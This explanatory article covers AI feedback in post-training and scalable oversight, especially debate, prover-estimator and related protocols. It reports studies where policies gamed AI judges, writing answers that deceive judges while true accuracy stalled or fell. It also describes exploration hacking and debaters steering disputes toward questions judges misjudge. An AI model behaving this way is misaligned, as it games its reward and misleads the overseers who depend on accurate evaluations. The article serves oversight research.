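# Debate, recursive reward modelling and interpretability as extensions of AI feedback

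## Why is one AI labeller not enough?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. At that point it continues whatever text it receives, so developers train it further to answer questions as an assistant. Much of this post-training is reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, a judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The judge used to be a person, or a model of people's preferences. Now it is often another general-purpose language model, which is cheap and can mark almost any task. The model in training learns whatever the judge rewards, which sometimes includes bad answers that look good.

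### One training step

The model being trained, called the policy, samples several answers to a prompt from a dataset. The judge gives each answer a label or a score, which becomes a number called the reward. The reward is then used to update the policy's parameters.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this, compares each answer with the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update makes the tokens of the first two more probable and those of the last two less probable. The calculation uses only the rewards, so if the judge gave a 1 to a wrong answer, the policy learns from it exactly as it would from a right one.

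The policy starts out as a capable model, and developers do not want the hunt for reward to wreck it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the usual objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting one, and β sets the price of moving. This penalty is KL regularisation. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form: it gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

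Under that formula, if the judge overrates one answer by an amount b, the ideal policy favours it over an equally good answer by an extra factor of exp(b/β), which is about 148 when b = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The penalty limits how much a reward can change the policy, but it applies equally whether or not the reward is accurate.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and say which they prefer. Training requires far more scores than people can supply, so the developer trains a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model is a language model, usually a copy of the one about to be trained, that outputs a single number for how good an answer is. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this approach in 2022. According to Lambert, it used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.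 So even in RLHF, a model scores the answers during training, and people influence those scores indirectly, through their comparisons.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human labellers with a language model, which either labels the comparisons or scores answers directly during training. Anthropic introduced the term with constitutional AI, which starts from a list of principles written by people. A model criticises its own answers against a principle and rewrites them, and the developer fine-tunes on the rewritten versions. A model then reads two answers together with principles from the list and picks the better answer, and these choices replace human preferences in an otherwise ordinary RLHF run. A more recent variant gives the labelling model a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular prompt.

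Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that sets the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Lambert and colleagues coined the name in 2024 for their Tülu 3 models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model. Where such a check exists, there seems to be little reason to use an AI judge. But no such check exists for summaries of long documents, open-ended research or questions that involve competing values, which are the tasks where developers most want AI feedback.

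Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. Replacing noise with bias is worse for training than it sounds, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of updates, whereas a systematic error pushes the same way every time and a policy can learn it.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is produced, without doing the task any better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term (for length or flattery, for example) and noise. Hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays level or drops.

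A single AI judge can give a policy more reward as its accuracy falls. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A policy that is right 60% of the time earns a mean reward of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. During further training, the policy happens to learn a kind of wrong answer that persuades the judge. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but the judge now accepts 80% of its wrong answers, so its mean reward rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85.

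A developer who sees only the reward cannot tell this policy, which is right half the time, from a much more accurate one. If the judge's error rates had not changed, a policy would have needed to be right about 93% of the time to earn 0.85, so training appears very successful on a chart of reward against training steps.

### A judge with no answer key

In a single-author preprint, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) produced something close to this in practice. The experiment used models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The same model wrote four answers to each question and then judged them without a reference solution. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A separate check compared the final answers with the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training procedure had access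 to it.

For the main experiment, Zhou also kept the policy's accuracy low by requiring a short structured answer, which suppressed its reasoning. After two rounds with the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, but the judge accepted 91% of them, up from 65%. The inflation did not appear when Zhou ran the same procedure with the true answers as the reward, which shows that the judge was the cause.

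If a is the policy's accuracy, the gap between pass rate and accuracy equals (1 − a) times the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, minus a times the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − a, so it can't be large when the policy is nearly always right. When Zhou let the 4B model reason before answering, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap after self-play was only 0.086. The gap can be larger for a policy working near the edge of its ability, because it makes more errors.

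Adding more judges did not solve the problem in Zhou's experiments. Zhou showed the policy's answers to models from other families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and to a larger Qwen model. All of them accepted more of the wrong answers after self-play than before. A panel drawn from three model families, which passed an answer only when every member agreed, still let through 55% of the wrong ones, and training against the panel's verdict taught the policy to satisfy all three. Zhou's explanation is that every judge scores how plausible an answer looks, and voting cannot remove a weakness they all share.

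The change that worked in Zhou's experiment was requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. On a subset of 128 questions, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems when it tried. In a parallel test on programming problems, committing to an answer first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse, because the small model's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method is therefore not much use for tasks the judge cannot do itself.

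Another reason for caution is that the core study covers easy mathematics under an artificial handicap. The effect does not always appear even there. In a repetition with a Gemma policy, three of five runs showed the inflation and two showed none.

### Do better judges help?

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for general instructions, where no answer key exists. The researchers used a large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge that scored answers from 0 to 9, and treated its scores as correct. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having been trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores. Each smaller judge then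 supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO on three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

With the non-reasoning judges, most policies reached the maximum reward of 9, but the gold judge's scores for the same policies rose for a time and then fell badly. This happened at every judge size. A larger judge only delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. KL regularisation didn't prevent the decline either. With the 14B judge, four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all led to similar gold-judge scores.

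Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges learned to write answers that deceive the judge instead of carrying out the request. These answers also deceived the gold judge, which kept giving the policies higher scores, so the reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem until the researchers read the outputs. The deception carried over to Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the small Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

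The study found two failures. A gold-standard judge exposed the first. The second is more worrying because it fooled that judge, and people found it by checking themselves. GPT-4.1 is an old model by late 2026, and a newer judge may well catch this particular trick, but comparing AI judges with each other would not have revealed it in this study.

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, the usual basis for choosing a judge, did not predict the problem either. The 14B non-reasoning judge scored slightly higher than the 4B reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the policies trained with the 14B judge were the ones that collapsed under the gold judge's evaluation. A fixed test set covers only the answers that models happen to write, so it can miss the judge's errors that a policy learns to exploit during training.

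Other work from 2026 found the same divergence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics, and scores from the training judge and a stronger judge rose together at first, then diverged. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the ordinary RLAIF baseline gained reward on mathematics problems while its accuracy fell.

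AI judges can still be useful. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that best-of-N selection, in which a judge picks the best of N sampled answers, consistently improved responses on open-ended tasks. Such selection also puts less pressure on the judge than training does because, as Lambert notes, it keeps the output much closer to the starting model. But when Zhou had a 1.7B model choose among 16 of its own programs, the gap between the judge's approval and the test results grew from 0.20 to 0.59, and the chosen programs were hardly better than a random pick. Whether a judge is good enough depends on the task and on how strong the optimisation against it is.

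### Overseeing a more capable model

In these experiments, researchers could catch the failure because they had a correct answer or a careful reader to check against. Safety researchers worry about cases where they have neither. A natural way to develop AI would be to have each generation of model judge the next, but the judge would then be weaker than the model it judges. Methods for a weaker evaluator to supervise a more capable model are called scalable oversight.

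Such a method is hard to test when nobody can tell whether the strong model's answers are right. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022, avoids this problem by using a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. The non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help, while the experts stay out of the process and provide the standard for marking the results. If the non-experts come close to the experts, the method has extracted knowledge from the model that its users could not have checked unaided.

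Three proposals try to give the judge more to go on than the answer and its own impression of it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, in which a model argues against the answer and earns a reward when it persuades the judge. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, developers train models to help the judge evaluate answers, use the assisted judge to train a policy on harder tasks, and then use the stronger models to help with evaluation at the next level. The interpretability proposal uses the policy's internal activations to supply or check the reward, in the hope that they differ between an answer the policy computes to be true and one that merely reads well.

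## How is debate meant to help a weak judge?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which one model points out faults in the opposing model's answer. The judge only has to decide whether those faults are real, which is often much easier than finding them unaided.

### The rules

Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each states an answer, and the answers may be identical. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so if a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and neither debater gains by going easy on the other.

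One model can play both sides of the debate, which is called self-play. Irving and colleagues took the idea from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing itself. A novice can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good, but can count the score at the end to see who won. Self-play also keeps the debaters evenly matched, because any improvement in one is an improvement in the other.

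The main difference from a training step in ordinary AI feedback is that the policy writes both sides of the debate, and the update favours the winner's answer and statements over the loser's. The 2018 proposal uses human judges, but because human judging is expensive, a reward model trained on their verdicts would judge most debates.

### Debate as a training method

These debates are meant to produce a reward for training. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without running a debate. If the method works, training has already made the policy unlikely to give answers that a critic could refute.

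Many papers also use the word "debate" for a different method, in which several models discuss a question at the time of use. In the standard example, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), three copies of ChatGPT answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 77% for one copy, 81% for a majority vote and 85% for this method. But the copies worked towards agreement, no judge named a winner, and the model's parameters did not change.

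Such discussion may not even improve answers much. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several discussion formats with a simple vote among five copies of a model. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best discussion format and 76.9% with the vote. These results are a good reason to be sceptical of group discussion, but they hardly bear on the 2018 proposal, which concerns what a model learns when it is rewarded for beating an opponent.

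A developer could also keep running debates after training. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) suggests trusting Alice's output at the time of use unless Bob points out a flaw. No person judges these debates, but Bob, unlike the ChatGPT copies, has been rewarded in training for finding flaws.

### Why should honesty win?

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

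The claim matters because it affects the debaters' incentives. Two honest debaters of equal skill each win half the time. If one switches to lying, that debater gains only if the lie beats an honest opponent more than half the time. If no lie can do that, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone.

This condition must hold for the best lie available on each question, so a good average is not enough. A judge might side with the honest debater in 80% of debates, but on a few topics a particular falsehood might still usually win. Training would tend to find those topics for the same reason that it finds an ordinary AI judge's errors.

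The honest debater can win only if the judge can settle the dispute that remains at the end. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues also worry that a true refutation may fail because it uses a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The honest debater must also find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Self-play prevents a strong liar from facing a weak critic, but it does not help when neither side can find the flaw.

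Training must also get close to the equilibrium. It could instead cycle. Once both debaters are honest, they may lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer need it, and then lying works again for a while. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds the problem of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them. The paper sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe. It concludes that nobody can yet make that argument convincingly, partly because there is no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking.

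### One line of argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would probably choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has no argument left that could change the judge's mind.

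The debaters never list the advantages of each place, and they can't change their answers. If Alice responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Alaska was not the best answer. The debate has narrowed from a comparison of every possible holiday to a question about how long it takes to get a passport.

Following one line of argument is enough only if the debaters choose that line well. If Bob has raised his strongest objection and Alice can answer it, the judge can infer that she could have answered the weaker ones too. That inference is less safe when a case rests on many small considerations, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise how the considerations add up and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, but they are not sure this works in general.

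### Finding one error in 1,024 steps

A long derivation shows most clearly how debate can reduce the judge's work. Suppose Alice defends a result that takes 1,024 steps to derive, and the only error is in step 700. The judge can check a single step but doesn't have time to check them all. Bob knows where the error is.

Alice states the intermediate result after step 512. Bob accepts it because everything up to there is correct, so the dispute must lie in steps 513 to 1,024. Alice then states the result after step 768. Bob rejects it, which narrows the dispute to steps 513 to 768. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds only step 700 remains. The judge checks whether it follows from the result of step 699. It doesn't, so Bob wins. A derivation of about a million steps would take only twenty rounds.

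The procedure also protects Alice when she is right. If the derivation has no error, Bob will end up at a valid step and lose, whichever halves he disputes.

The outcome depends heavily on whether Bob knows where the error is. If he knew only that the derivation contained an error and chose halves at random, he would reach the faulty step in one of every 1,024 debates on average. In the others, the judge would see a valid step and declare a false result correct.

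### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. This limit represents a judge who can do only a reasonable amount of work.

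Suppose first that one model gives this judge an answer and some evidence. The judge can then verify solutions to problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, a large sudoku may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a solution quickly. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a judge, the policy may similarly find an answer that the judge could never have found, but the judge still has to recognise that it is right.

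Many questions seem to have no short proof of this kind. For example, a single win by the first player in a complicated board game doesn't prove that the first player can force a win, because the opponent might have played better. But if two opposing players both play perfectly, the result of one game settles the question.

A debate has the same structure. Let H be the judge's algorithm, q the question, x₁, x₂, … Alice's statements and y₁, y₂, … Bob's. Alice can force a win if

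∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can choose a first statement, and then a new statement after each of Bob's replies, so that the judge accepts in the end whatever Bob says. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this one can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved this.

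The halving procedure helps explain how debate can settle disputes about computations that are far too long for anyone to check. A computer with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it repeats itself, but Alice and Bob can narrow the dispute to a single step in 100 rounds, and each intermediate state is only 100 bits long.

### What the analogy leaves out

An honest Alice would have to know the result of 2⁹⁹ steps to state the midpoint of that computation. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no trained model has. The halving procedure also fails for computations that involve chance. A liar could choose "random" outcomes that each look plausible but are extremely improbable in combination, and the judge would find nothing wrong with any single step.

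Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols that address both problems. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is. The protocols require debaters to write out their reasoning in steps that people could check in full, given enough time. It is unclear how much of a capable model's reasoning can be written out this way.

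The more recent *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob gives the location of an error, and the judge looks only there. For a computation with 1,024 elementary logical operations, the judge reads 13 bits: ten for the location and three for the operation's two inputs and its output. In general, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length of the input. The paper's figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input ignores a constant factor. Its formula gives about 63, which is still very little reading, if the judge's full check would take n³ operations for an input of length n. But the debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models behave this way.

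All of these theorems assume the judge rules correctly on the last small question. The PSPACE theorem also lets the designer choose a suitable judging algorithm for each problem, whereas a developer has to use whatever person or model is available. If an AI judge favours confident or long statements, the debaters can learn to exploit that instead of arguing well. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies, which seems right. The results show that a weak judge does not rule out strong supervision in principle, but they do not establish whether any actual judge is good enough.

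### The MNIST experiment

The 2018 paper includes one experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues first trained it to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels, then kept it fixed.

Both debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels to the judge. In the main version, the liar had to commit to a digit at the start, and the judge decided which of the two claimed digits fitted the revealed pixels better. The honest debater got credit for an image only if it won against all nine possible lies. In a harder version, the liar didn't commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

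| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Accuracy after debate, no commitment | Accuracy after debate, liar commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The version without commitment is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both. The gain is 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six, which is substantial given that a liar picked half the pixels. People usually quote the larger gains in the last column, but there the judge compares only two digits.

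OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), suggests the result occurs because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. The number of turns also matters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a generalised version of the game in which debaters reveal true facts to a judge who reasons correctly from them. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, an honest debater can reveal them all and the judge reaches the right answer. With fewer turns, the judge's error can be large.

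The experiment is weak evidence about debates in language. A debater can choose misleading pixels but can't lie about their values, whereas a sentence can be false, vague or ambiguous. The experiment also didn't test whether self-play leads a model to argue honestly, because the debaters didn't learn. A search algorithm chose their moves by trying out thousands of continuations on the judge itself. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe having people debate physics problems in free text at OpenAI in 2019. The dishonest debater could often keep the discussion away from the flawed part of the argument.

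## What could make an honest debater lose?

Halving a long derivation exposes Alice's error only if Bob knows where the error is. An honest Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. Beth Barnes described this difficulty in 2020, after experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument has so many steps that neither debater has the computing power to find its flaw.

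### A flaw that neither side can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. In a small version, Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she is claiming that no number from 2 to 89 divides 8,051. Bob knows that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Alice splits her claim into two halves, that there is no factor from 2 to 45 and that there is none from 46 to 89. Bob disputes the second half, then whichever half of that contains 83, and after a few more rounds the judge only has to divide 8,051 by 83.

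Now suppose Alice's number has 600 digits and is the product of two large random primes. Bob can still be sure that it isn't prime, because the Miller–Rabin test shows this quickly without producing a factor. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors, and RSA encryption relies on that. The possible factors run up to about 10³⁰⁰, so the halving takes about 1,000 rounds and Bob has to guess in every one. Unless he guesses right every time, the debate ends with a number that doesn't divide Alice's, and the judge sides with her.

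Alice can do this without knowing the factors either, so making Bob as capable as Alice doesn't help him. Here, Bob could ask the judge to run the Miller–Rabin test and ignore the ranges. Many questions have no such shortcut, which leaves the judge with a long, unrefuted argument that could be sound or obfuscated. Accepting all such arguments rewards liars, but rejecting them all punishes honest debaters whose case is long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training is likely to produce obfuscated arguments in some settings, since they arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

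### Writing the argument out in full

The doubly-efficient protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023 prevent obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument. To claim that a range contains no factor, she has to write out a division for every number in it, which is impossible for 10³⁰⁰ numbers. If her number is prime, she can write a short proof instead.

Bob can find any error by going through the steps, which takes about as much computation as Alice used to write them. Limited computing power is therefore enough for him if the written argument is a manageable length.

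Writing everything out takes a lot of work. A model defending a piece of software, for example, would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The doubly-efficient protocols require this, whereas debaters in the 2018 game only had to spell out the part in dispute.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, goes back to following one branch of the argument but gives Bob an easier job. He estimates the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

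1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which covers how they depend on one another as well as how likely each one is.
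4. A random draw from this distribution makes each subclaim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance turns the results into a verdict on the claim. If the verdicts would on average be lower than Bob's earlier probability, and Alice called it too high, she gains the difference on average. If she named the wrong direction, she loses it. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the claim.
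6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

In the prime-number debate, Bob initially gives "prime" a probability of zero, and Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob doesn't know which range contains the factor, so he answers that exactly one does and that all ten are equally likely. Every draw from this distribution makes "prime" false, which matches his initial estimate, so Alice earns nothing. She then has to pick a range. It probably contains no factor, so the 90% probability Bob gave to "no factor here" is off by 0.1. If she splits that range into ten again, he will be off by about 0.01 in the next round. Alice's rewards depend on the size of his errors, so the obfuscated argument earns her almost nothing.

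An honest Alice can still win against a dishonest Bob. Suppose the right answer is yes and Bob gives it a probability of 0.2, an error of 0.8. If his probabilities for her subclaims imply a different figure, she is rewarded for the difference. If they do imply 0.2, at least one of them must also be wrong, and she continues with the one furthest from the truth. Eventually Bob either contradicts himself or gives a probability that a human judges to be wrong.

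### Stability

This works only if Bob can't spread his error so thinly that it disappears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's breakdown of the claim to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of coming out different from the truth. The breakdown is ρ-stable if

P(the verdict on the claim changes) ≤ ρ · ε

for every ε and every such distribution. With ρ = 4, Bob's error of 0.8 can shrink to 0.2 in the next round and to 0.05 in the one after, but no faster. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round to make up for this.

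If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. But if a claim holds only when all of its 100 subclaims hold, ρ = 100. Bob can answer that exactly one of the 100 is false and that he doesn't know which. The claim then comes out false in every draw, although he is off by only one percentage point on each subclaim. An honest Bob would give the same answer to an obfuscated argument, and the protocol rejects both because it cannot tell the two cases apart.

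The protocol is therefore unsuitable for most mathematical proofs, where one bad step ruins the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a program could check mathematical subclaims while debate handles those that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They also argue that people should distrust any argument that depends on dozens of fuzzy judgements all being exactly right. That seems fair for empirical science, but software is often more like a proof than a literature review.

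### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem bounds Alice's payoff from below and above. If she can break questions down stably and knows the answer to every subclaim, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions against any Bob, however powerful, where d is the depth of the debate. But for any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob who can limit her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly.

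Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It builds him with an algorithm nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him.

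The original preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found the error and later joined the paper as authors. The corrected version, dated July 2026, defines stability in terms of the overall probability of each subclaim.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the same three researchers, offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can then win by showing that her case is too sensitive to small errors, or he can pick a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion, when most do not. At least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random. If she claims 50 of 99, a single false subclaim would overturn the majority,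 and Bob can object that her case is too sensitive.

In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. Prover-estimator debate is guaranteed to give good results only on average over many questions, and only if Bob adapts to a strategy that Alice has already fixed. The new protocol should be easier to train with for this reason. But Bob's chance of catching a lie falls by a factor of ρ at each level. With ρ = 4 and five levels, his chance is 1 in 1,024, and it would take about 4,700 debates to catch a given lie with 99% probability. That is far less work than checking all 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each level, but it is still a lot of debates for one question.

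Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d such questions. When a claim needs all its subclaims to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the search is no less work than checking everything. Within this model of the judge, good rules can remove the incentive to use obfuscated arguments, but they can't make the hidden flaw easy to find.

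### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails* (AAAI Summer Symposium Series, 2026), Guan and Hou trained language models with prover-estimator debate. They used separate copies of Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for Alice and Bob, and repeated the experiment with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test with passages several thousand words long. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

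Guan and Hou updated Bob in every iteration on the judge's labels, using the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome. They updated Alice every fifth iteration with GRPO and a KL penalty. Neither learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. Alice's average reward was mostly negative with the 1B model and close to zero with the larger ones. In the 1B run, her KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, so training had hardly changed her.

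A sample debate from the 3B model helps explain this. Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 0.5. Guan and Hou conclude that four assumptions of the theory failed: Bob's probabilities were inaccurate, the breakdowns were not stable, the players did not learn to respond well to each other, and the judge's feedback was noisy.

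They call these failures structural rather than a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish that. They name small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, and the 8B run took four days for only 120 iterations. They also trained Bob on the judge's labels, whereas in the protocol he learns from the opposite of Alice's reward. The experiment didn't include deliberately obfuscated arguments. It shows that models this small can't yet carry out this kind of debate. An experiment with a model that can break a claim into relevant subclaims would test the incentives more fairly.

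### How much hangs on the judge

In all of these protocols, the judge has to answer only a small question at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define Debate Query Complexity as the minimum number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to always reach the right verdict. The definition does not limit how much the debaters write.

The logarithmic growth in the number of bits the judge reads is close to the best possible. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach at most about 2^ℓ different positions. So if the answer may depend on any bit of a million-bit question, the judge needs to read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random barely reduces this number.

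Obfuscated arguments can't arise in this analysis, because Bob has unlimited computing power and always finds the flaw. The analysis also assumes that everyone knows exactly how the judge decides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings nobody understands.

The less a judge reads, the more each mistake matters. Random mistakes are manageable, because a developer can ask several judges. If five judges each answer a question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if the question touches on a common misconception, so that each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right about 16% of the time. That is worse than a single judge, and adding more judges would lower it further.

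A dishonest debater can also look for such questions. Suppose a dispute could end at any of 1,000 small questions, and people systematically misjudge ten of them. A question picked at random would cause an error 1% of the time, but a debater who can steer the dispute to one of the ten wins every time. In prover-estimator debate, Alice both writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this kind of problem judge hacking in their 2026 paper *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols: A Call for Solutions*.

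People do make systematic errors of this kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), participants read debates between language models about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick. These tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by an estimated amount ranging from 7.1 percentage points for logical fallacies to 11.1 for long-windedness. Speaking order mattered more, as participants were right 63% of the time when the side naming the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

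A developer can balance the speaking order, but the tricks are harder to remove. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. The researchers had instructed the models to use these tricks, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would discover them in training. They probably would, though, because the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned to deceive AI judges without being instructed to.

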